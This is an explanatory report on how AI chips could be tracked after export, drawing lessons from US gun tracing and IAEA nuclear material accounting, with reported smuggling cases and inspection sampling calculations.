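# Tracking AI chips: lessons from other controlled goods

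## AI chips, their supply chain and what it means to track a good

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia: the H100, its successor the H200, and the faster B200 from the Blackwell generation. Developers wire thousands of them together to train a leading model and need more to serve it to users, so the number of chips a country's companies can use limits how much AI they can build and run. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips, above all to China, but its officials have few ways to learn where a chip goes after a lawful first sale. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed tracking chips after export, for instance through the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill. Their proposals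 borrow from systems that governments built for guns, nuclear material, supercomputers, medicines and other controlled goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. It controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company needs a BIS licence to send a controlled chip to a controlled destination. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the restrictions are meant to limit the computing power, or "compute", that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, whether military or civilian.

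The licensing rules for AI chips have changed several times. BIS issued the first controls on advanced chips as a class on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in April 2025 the Commerce Department added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit within the earlier limits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again and began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

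Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a place, user or use that the authorities have not approved. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discussed how BIS detects diversion with Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of an assessment of location checks by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The agency uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Feldgoise thinks it unrealistic to expect these to stop all smuggling; the aim is to find and break up the large rings. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

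### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs the B200 and sends the design files to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints many copies of the chip on a disc of silicon. Diversion can begin at this stage, before there is a finished chip to number, if the company placing the order is a front. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the danger that Chinese shell companies order AI chips of their own from TSMC or Samsung. No shipment goes missing in such a case, because the deception is about who the customer is. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre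 chip. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways of rebutting that presumption.

A packaging company cuts up the disc, joins each chip to its memory and tests the result. The finished GPU has a serial number. It also has a cryptographic key inside the silicon, which is harder to remove and lets the GPU prove its identity over a network. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described this feature in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and Nvidia already uses it commercially.

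Next, a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell mounts the GPU in a server, commonly with seven others, and puts a serial-number sticker on the case. After that, invoices and shipping papers mostly refer to the server. The server may be sold through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and Feldgoise counts each sale as an opportunity for smugglers. Many of the sales take place outside the United States, where American investigators cannot easily step in. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A consignment can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

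*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, traced some of these movements through procurement notices, trade data and company registers. Chinese universities and research institutes spent $1.7 million on at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, buying them within larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Trade records showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

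Kondi's remaining route depends on ownership and involves far larger sums. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. McGuire, citing *New York Times* reporting, says its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after the US barred sales to China-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Suppliers could then ship to Megaspeed without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

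### Four jobs

A tracking system has to identify each item, record who holds it, check that the record is accurate, and act when it is not. These are separate tasks, and a system can do any one of them well and still fail at the next.

The Supermicro case is a failure of identification. American prosecutors accuse employees of the company of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a man in a rented warehouse in Southeast Asia loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer to put them on dummy machines. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cites an earlier case, reported by *The Information*, in which smugglers who had warning of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on others. Both schemes could work even if the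 register was correct and the inspection took place as planned, because the serial numbers could be moved or copied to other machines. An inspector who checked the GPU's identity through its built-in key would have been much harder to fool.

Megaspeed is a better example of checking. Epoch AI quotes press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, which leaves a gap of 50,000. Comparing import records with a physical count is enough to find such a gap, even if nobody saw a chip leave. The gap doesn't prove that the chips were diverted, since they could be in storage or at a site that nobody visited. Epoch AI therefore puts the number that went to China at anywhere from zero to 50,000.

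Someone then has to act on the information that tracking provides. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the list did not bind other sellers, and according to McGuire, Megaspeed went on receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers. A shared registry of which identified items exist, who holds them and where might have helped if the other sellers had been required to consult it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats a central registry as a separate mechanism to combine with a technical location check.

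Companies have long tracked valuable production runs by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees watched the run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chips and each transfer between them. It is expensive, relies on the escorts' honesty and is hard to extend to millions of chips.

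### Where a chip is, who uses it, and for what

Suppose all four jobs go well and BIS knows for certain that a GPU is in Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece against tracking, points out that the chip could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This seems right, but it is a reason to also find out who is using the chip and for what, and only a weak reason not to track its location.

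Remote use matters most in practice. A cloud customer rents computing power over the internet, and the chip never leaves its rack. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. (H100-equivalents measure computing power as a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so a B200 counts for about 2.5.) That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. Even a perfect location system would not have detected this use, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

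Until recently such renting was mostly legal. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capability, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, which makes the threshold about 760 H100s. The rule also covers a change of use after export, so a chip can go from lawful to unlawful without being moved when its owner signs a new customer, and the evidence will be in customer records.

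A chip may also be in China lawfully. Under the licensing policy of January 2026, whose conditions appear in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China may reach half of what the maker ships to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in storage in Hong Kong, which US export law counts as part of China. An inspector would need the registry as well as a location check to distinguish a licensed chip there from a smuggled one.

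Establishing what a user does with a chip is even harder. Knowing that a firm rents a thousand GPUs does not show whether the firm is using them to train a weapons model or a shopping assistant.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he conceded at the December 2026 hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He gave no number, and McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings failed to establish.

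Tavenner cites "one estimate" of "over 450,000" advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, without naming its author. The estimate is most likely Epoch AI's, which has a central count of 466,000 chips for the two years and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 looks like a closer match, but it is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is about 660,000 in that unit, because many of the chips were faster Blackwells. That total would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

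Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on exports and the other on dealers in China. For the first, its researchers added up the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 that they found in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips. They reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Dealers are fairly visible because selling such chips is legal within China, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 in July 2024. The researchers then added an allowance for chips that reach their users without passing through this market. They used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range to get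 a spread of totals. The export estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer estimate 700,000. A blend of the two gave the total of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is that wide mostly because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the same study gives 60% as the upper limit). Each chip in a known case therefore represents ten smuggled chips if the detection rate is 10%, but only 1.25 if it is 80%. Sales per dealer are just as uncertain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. A single case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment became public.

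Several estimates of chip smuggling share inputs, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Grunewald and Tim Fist made the earliest of these estimates, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk used that median as its own figure for 2024, and Epoch AI built its dealer model on the same ranges. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the Chinese market, the later estimates contain some of the same error.

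Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this size supports the view that billions of dollars' worth of goods are being smuggled, although mismatches in trade statistics can have innocent causes.

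Two of the known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. A system that caught only bulk diversion would therefore have caught most of these chips. But large schemes are presumably easier to discover, so the undetected cases may look different.

### What kind of good a chip is

Whether a method that worked for rifles or uranium would work for chips depends on a few plain facts about the goods.

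| Property | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Number of units | Millions. World stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, by an Epoch AI figure that ChinaTalk cite; China alone legally bought about 1.5 million H20s |
| Price | Roughly $25,000 to $35,000 per chip in the larger cases that Epoch AI list; about $30,000 in the university purchases that Kondi found |
| Makers | A handful of designers, with Nvidia far ahead, and very few foundries able to make the chips |
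| Useful life | Several years at least: the A100, released in 2020, still appears in smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 |
| Countable or bulk | Countable, each with its own number and, in recent Nvidia GPUs, its own key |
| Detectable from a distance | Hardly. A chip gives off no telltale radiation, and it can report its position only if it is running and connected |

Chips are closer to cars than to pills in price and number, so a tracking system could afford to spend a good deal on each one. The small number of makers also helps, because nearly every chip passes through a few factories where someone can give it an identity before its first sale. The main weakness is that chips are easy to conceal. A large data centre's cooling plant and power lines are visible from the air, but the chips inside are not, and satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls. BIS also cares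 more about total computing power than about the number of chips. A buyer who cannot get a thousand B200s can do much of the same work with 2,500 H100s, which an inspector checking only B200s would miss.

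## Tracing guns through dealers' records since 1968

The United States requires a serial number on every gun that a company makes or imports for sale, but keeps no central list of who owns most of them. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns needs a federal licence. Licensed businesses must record every gun they receive and every gun they pass on, and a dealer who sells to a member of the public must also keep a form identifying the buyer. The records stay with the business, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, asks it for the relevant entry when police recover a gun.

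The serial number goes on the frame or receiver, the main structural part that holds the firing mechanism. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains, the law treats that part as a firearm in its own right, so a gun keeps its serial number when its barrel is replaced. The stickers in the Supermicro case were much easier to separate from the goods. The GPU is the closest equivalent to a receiver in a server, because a smuggler who left it behind would have nothing worth selling.

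### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

When police find a pistol after a shooting, they send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia. Staff there use the markings to identify the maker, or the importer if the pistol is foreign, and ask where it went. The maker names a wholesaler, the wholesaler names a dealer, and the dealer looks up the serial number and finds the form the buyer filled out. Each of these licensees has 24 hours to answer. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center*, a dealer who fails to answer must send in three years of records, then new ones every month.

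Many large makers, importers and wholesalers let the centre's staff search their electronic sales records. The service is voluntary, and staff can search only by serial number, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025). They get the entry for that one gun, and the rest of the data stays with the company. Nvidia and the server makers could offer BIS the same kind of lookup without handing over their customer lists.

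ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025, and annual requests grew by nearly 70% over ten years, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget* (2026). ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that tracing identified a buyer for 79.8% of the guns recovered in the United States in 2023, up from 74.7% in 2017. The rate is lower across all requests, including those from foreign police, with roughly 75% producing a lead (ATF 2026).

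A routine trace takes seven to ten days on average, but NBC News' *'It's just insanity'* reported waits of 12 to 14 days during a rise in shootings. The centre aims to finish urgent traces within 24 hours, and an official told NBC Chicago that it often needs only hours or minutes. After the July 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, an urgent trace of the gun left at the scene gave investigators the name of a man they had not suspected, and police arrested him within hours.

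### Why the trail stops at the first sale

Only licensed businesses have to keep these records. If the first buyer sells the gun to a neighbour, or a burglar takes it, no dealer makes an entry and the trace ends with the first buyer. Of the traces that reached a buyer in 2022 and 2023, 56% involved a gun found with someone else and 13% a gun found with the buyer. ATF knew of no possessor in the remaining 31%. Where it did know of one, the gun had changed hands in about four cases out of five.

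A trace follows a gun from its maker to its first retail sale, so it misses any later resale by a shop, such as a pawnbroker's sale of the gun ten years later. ATF partly fills this gap by requiring some dealers to report the used guns they take in, without the previous owners' names. The requirement applies to dealers if, in the previous year, ATF traced to them at least 25 guns that police had recovered within three years of sale.

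A single trace often gives detectives only a person to interview, but many traces together are more informative. Police recovered half of the guns traced in 2023 within 2.9 years of sale, and ATF regards an interval under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. Dealers must also report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. Such sales accounted for almost 10% of the guns ATF traced to a buyer in 2023.

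In one Atlanta case, a dealer reported young men paying cash for military-style weapons in bulk. ATF traced about 116 guns, which led it to more dealers and straw purchasers (people who buy on someone else's behalf), and then to a ring smuggling guns to a Mexican cartel. A chip distributor could start a similar investigation by reporting an odd bulk order.

Tracing depends on dealers keeping honest and complete records. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 8,472 compliance inspections, enough to cover about one licensee in fifteen. Just over half found no violations. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns received and sold.

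### Closed dealers and the ban on a register

Dealers who close for good must send their records to ATF within 30 days. ATF used these records to complete 46% of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023. The archive is also unwieldy. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule, puts it at about 1.3 billion images, with some 6.8 million more records arriving each month in 2025. NBC News found boxes of paper along nearly every corridor and in 40 shipping containers outside.

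Congress has forbidden ATF to turn the archive into a proper database. From fiscal year 1979, budget laws barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records, and the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibited a federal register of guns, owners or sales. ATF therefore stores the records as images that staff cannot search by name or text recognition. The Fulcrum reports that the agency runs software with some features disabled to comply.

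The ban slows traces, but they would still stop at the first buyer without it. With a searchable register of dealers' sales, investigators would find the same name sooner. They could follow a gun further only if the law made private sellers report their sales too, whether the reports went to a central office or stayed with a local dealer.

The United States does keep a central register for a few kinds of weapon, including machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles. Owners must get ATF's approval before each transfer, so the register should show the current owner as well as the first. This system creates a lot of paperwork. ATF received 1.45 million applications in fiscal year 2025. Since the tax on most of these weapons fell to zero in January 2026, it has received about 72,000 a week, two to three times the previous volume.

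Canada extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns in the 1990s, then abolished that part of its register in 2012. The scheme relied on owners to declare guns they already had. Its compliance rate could only be estimated, because nobody knew how many guns were in private hands. A chip register could avoid this problem for new chips by starting at the factory, where the maker knows how many it has produced. Owners of chips already sold would still need to declare them.

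### The privacy objection

Gun-rights groups distrust even the present archive. They fear that a register of owners would lead to confiscation, and according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026), Gun Owners of America considers the long-term storage of sale records to be effectively a register. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told the Senate in early 2026 that the agency takes care to keep the files unsearchable by name. A federal audit in 2016 found that the imaging system complied with the law, but that ATF had not always obeyed the spending restriction. The groups' fear has some basis, because the government already holds the images and a later Congress could lift the ban on searching them.

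In May 2026 ATF proposed to meet the objection by destroying closed dealers' records after 20 or 30 years and letting working dealers discard theirs at the same age. In fiscal year 2024, 49,920 of the 464,325 successful traces (11%) relied on records more than 20 years old. ATF emphasizes that this percentage is falling, while *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), written for the gun-control group Everytown, emphasizes that such records still support tens of thousands of traces a year. The dispute was still going on in November, when a House committee held the hearing covered in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts* (Knighton, 2026). A chip register with a time limit this long would lose almost nothing useful, since a 20-year-old accelerator is of no use for training a leading model.

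The usual reply to the privacy objection to a chip register is that the buyers are mostly companies. ATF's proposal offers some support for this reply. The agency would keep makers' and importers' acquisition records permanently, partly because they show guns moving between businesses and can't be used to find out which citizens own them. Nearly every entry in a register of data-centre chips would also record a transfer between businesses, and a threshold could exclude the graphics cards that people buy for games.

 

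Companies have their own reasons to object to a list of who holds how many chips. A rival that obtained the list could see each company's capacity, and foreign intelligence agencies would have reason to steal it. Officials could reduce these risks by querying each seller's records one serial number at a time, as ATF does with the large gun makers, but they could not then add up a buyer's total holdings.

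### Guns without numbers

The duty to put serial numbers on guns falls on licensed businesses, so people who make guns for their own use don't have to mark them. For years companies sold kits with an almost finished frame or receiver, which ATF did not count as a firearm. A buyer could get a kit without a background check and finish the gun at home, and police who later recovered it had no serial number to trace. Everytown (2026) counts 92,702 privately made guns that police submitted for tracing between 2017 and 2023, about 3% of all the guns submitted in those years (Everytown itself gives 4%).

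In 2022 ATF issued a rule that extended the definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can "readily" complete, making them subject to requirements for serial numbers, sale records and background checks. The rule also gives dealers seven days to mark any unnumbered gun they take into stock. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a kit is not a weapon under the 1968 Act. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people call an unfinished object a weapon when its intended function is obvious, and that completing some kits takes no more work than converting a starter gun, which the Act expressly covers. The Court left makers of particular kits free to argue that the rule does not cover their product.

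That decision concerned only what the 1968 Act allows. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held key parts of the same rule unconstitutional. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that he found the eight-factor test for "readily" too vague to tell people when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His injunction protects the kit maker Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

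Home production doesn't threaten a chip register, because nobody can finish an H100 at home. But chip regulators, like gun regulators, must decide when an unfinished product counts as a controlled one. BIS's presumption about foundry orders from unapproved designers leaves less room for dispute than ATF's eight factors, but it also catches some harmless designs.

### Tracing a seized chip

If customs officers seized a smuggled server, BIS could trace its GPUs much as ATF traces a pistol. Nvidia would name the server maker, the server maker would name the distributor, and so on down the chain. The government would have to require each seller to keep records and answer trace requests promptly, but it would not need a central database.

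Such a rule would be hard to apply abroad. ATF can revoke an American gun dealer's licence, but a reseller in Malaysia may not have an American licence. A shell company also would not send its records to the US government before closing. Nearly half of gun traces rely on the records of closed dealers, so this would be a serious gap. The trace would probably end at the last genuine company in the chain. Investigators could at least ask that company what it knew about its customer, and sellers might be more careful if they expected the question. BIS could narrow the gap by requiring each exporter to collect the next buyer's details before shipping.

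A more basic difficulty is that a trace has to start from a recovered item. American police submit about half a million guns a year for tracing because criminals use them, drop them and get caught with them. A chip in a Chinese data centre can run for years without any American official seeing it, and by the time it turns up it may have done most of its useful work. Tracing would not have revealed the gap at Megaspeed, which was found by comparing records with stock. Gun dealers' books were never meant to allow that comparison for guns already sold.

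## Nuclear material accounts and inspections since the 1970s

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, centre on comparing records with stock. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made safeguards compulsory for every member except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

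The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the agreements that the other members sign. A country that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether in its territory or under its control elsewhere. The agency must notice in good time if enough material for a bomb goes missing, but it does not have to show who took it or what they did with it.

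This puts the burden of explanation on whoever holds the goods. Under a similar rule for chips, the gap of 50,000 GPUs at Megaspeed would itself have been a finding. The company would have had to produce the chips or account for them, and BIS would not have needed to prove that any had gone to China.

### Drawings, zones and balances

Safeguards on a new plant start with its drawings. The government sends the IAEA a description of the plant's layout, the material it will handle, the route the material will take and how staff will account for it. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the building, looking for discrepancies such as a pipe that the drawings don't show. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agency also uses the drawings to divide the plant into "material balance areas" and to choose where staff will take measurements.

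Governments once had until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived at a new facility to send its drawings to the IAEA. They must now send them as soon as they decide to build, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran. The change gives inspectors more time to plan, and it makes any large nuclear building suspicious from the start if the government has not reported it.

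For a data centre, the equivalent would be a plan of the power supply, cooling and racks, sent to BIS before the chips ship. The chips alone in a cluster of 50,000 H100s draw about 35 megawatts, so BIS would have reason to question an order of that size for a 10-megawatt site.

A material balance area can be a storeroom, a process line or a whole reactor. Staff record everything that enters and leaves it. At set times, typically once a year, they measure everything inside and work out the balance:

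MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A storeroom that starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 25 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 35 kg. If staff find 34.6 kg, the MUF is 0.4 kg. The government reports the result to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records, weigh containers and take samples for analysis.

The same sum works for a data centre. If it starts with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 and returns 500 to the maker, it should have 11,500. If inspectors count 11,380, 120 are missing. Inspectors could also identify the missing accelerators by serial number, which is not possible for 0.4 kg of missing plutonium.

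### How much is enough to matter

The IAEA does not try to detect the loss of every gram. It plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for what it would lose in processing. The amount depends on the material, and so does the time that the agency expects a country to need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The glossary gives these figures:

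| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in pure compounds such as oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
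| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7%. The time needed to turn nuclear material into a weapon affects how often inspectors visit. According to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines require highly enriched uranium to be checked every month.

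Chips have no natural significant quantity, because no particular number of them makes a dangerous AI model possible, so a regulator would have to choose a figure. BIS has already chosen one for a related purpose. Its November 2026 rule on remote access applies starting at about 760 H100-equivalents. Counting in H100-equivalents would account for differences between chips, as separate figures for uranium and plutonium account for differences between those materials. It would also stop a smuggler from staying under the limit by taking fewer but faster chips.

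Inspectors also have less time to detect a missing chip than missing nuclear material, because a smuggled GPU needs no conversion and can be used as soon as someone plugs it in. With a yearly count, a chip that disappears at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average. If the chip has a useful life of five years, those six months are a tenth of that life, and probably the most valuable part.

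### Why plutonium accounts never quite balance

Some nuclear material comes in separate, identifiable units, such as reactor fuel assemblies, which the IAEA calls "items". It calls loose powders, liquids and gases "bulk material". A reprocessing plant handles material in bulk because it dissolves used fuel in acid to recover the plutonium. Staff calculate how much plutonium they have from volumes and concentrations, and some of it sticks to the pipes.

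Suppose such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, and the error in its yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1%, a common planning figure for reprocessing. The standard deviation is then 8 kg, or one significant quantity. In about one year in three, the MUF would be more than 8 kg above or below zero even if nobody had taken any plutonium.

Inspectors could limit false alarms to one year in twenty by raising the alarm only when the MUF exceeds 13.2 kg. But a government would then have to take about 26 kg before they had a 95% chance of noticing. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, they would need to cut the measurement error from 1% to 0.3%. More frequent balances help detect a sudden theft, but a government that took a little each month could keep each loss within the measurement error.

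Finished chips avoid this problem because they are separate items that can be counted exactly, and a second count can check the first. The problem remains at the foundry, where some of the chips on each silicon wafer fail testing. If outsiders knew the failure rate only to within two percentage points, someone could remove 2,000 working chips out of every 100,000 as supposed rejects without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. A chip register would therefore need to cover rejected chips and their destruction as well as the chips that pass.

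### Seals and cameras

Remeasuring everything at each visit would take too long, so inspectors try to preserve what they already know, which the IAEA calls maintaining "continuity of knowledge". After weighing a container, an inspector closes it with a seal, such as a loop of wire or optical fibre with a unique pattern. The seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened the container, though it cannot stop them from doing so. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record the places where material might leave, such as the pool that holds a reactor's used fuel. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors can still rely on the earlier measurement.

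Seals would suit chips in storage. An inspector could scan and seal a crate of GPUs in a warehouse like those in Hong Kong, then check only the seal on later visits. Seals would work less well on running servers because technicians open them to replace failed parts, so most broken seals would have an innocent explanation. Cameras at the server hall doors would interfere less with the technicians' work, but they could miss a GPU carried out in a bag.

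### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors can check a random sample when they cannot check everything. The IAEA's standard agreement text lists statistical techniques and random sampling among the ways to keep safeguards cost-effective. A short calculation gives the sample size.

Suppose an owner declares N items, of which d are in fact missing, and inspectors choose n items from the list at random. They learn nothing if all the missing items happen to be among the N − n that they leave unchecked. For any one missing item, the chance of this is (N − n)/N. Given that it escapes, the chance for the next is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through all d of them. When d is small compared with the number of unchecked items, each of these fractions is close to 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing every one is about

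(1 − n/N)^d

If β is the largest chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, they set this expression equal to β, take the d-th root of both sides and solve for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Take a company that declares 10,000 chips of which 100 are missing, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of overlooking the loss. The hundredth root of 0.05 is about 0.9705. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.0295, and multiplying by 10,000 gives about 295 checks. (The exact product of fractions gives 294, so the shortcut errs slightly on the safe side.) The effort depends heavily on how small a loss the inspectors want to catch:

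| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 100 | about 295 |
| 1,000 | about 30 |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 100 chips or more, inspectors need to check about 3 × N/d chips at random, where N is the size of the stock and d is the number missing. The number of checks therefore depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. About 300 checks would be enough to detect a 1% loss from a stock of 10,000 or of a million. The large number of chips in the world is therefore less of an obstacle to finding large diversions than it seems. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were missing, fewer than ten random checks would have given inspectors a 95% chance of asking for one that the company could not produce.

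Small losses from large stocks are harder to find. To detect 760 missing chips among a million, inspectors would need about 3,900 checks, perhaps spread over hundreds of buildings. Mounting eight GPUs in each server doesn't save inspectors much work. If smugglers removed whole servers, a loss of 100 chips would be about 13 servers out of 1,250, and inspectors would have to open roughly 257 of the rest.

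The formula rests on assumptions that a smuggler would try to break. Inspectors must choose the chips themselves, at random, and the owner must not learn the choice early enough to bring missing chips back. The list of 10,000 must also be complete, since inspectors can sample only the chips on it.

A check must also expose a missing chip every time. If a dummy with a copied sticker fools inspectors half the time, the number of checks needed doubles to about 590. If dummies always fool inspectors, no sample is large enough, and inspectors would have to query each sampled GPU's built-in key instead.

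Finally, nothing may move between sites during the check. Otherwise, an owner with two data centres could show inspectors a server in one on Monday and the same server, with a new sticker, in the other on Thursday. Built-in keys would defeat this trick too, but the owner could still say that an absent chip was in transit. Inspectors would have to freeze movements for a few days or visit all the sites at once.

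### Iraq's undeclared programme

Sampling declared material cannot reveal undeclared stocks. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the IAEA was already visiting.

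Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which had concentrated on declared sites. Inspectors also repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites in other countries. In each case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

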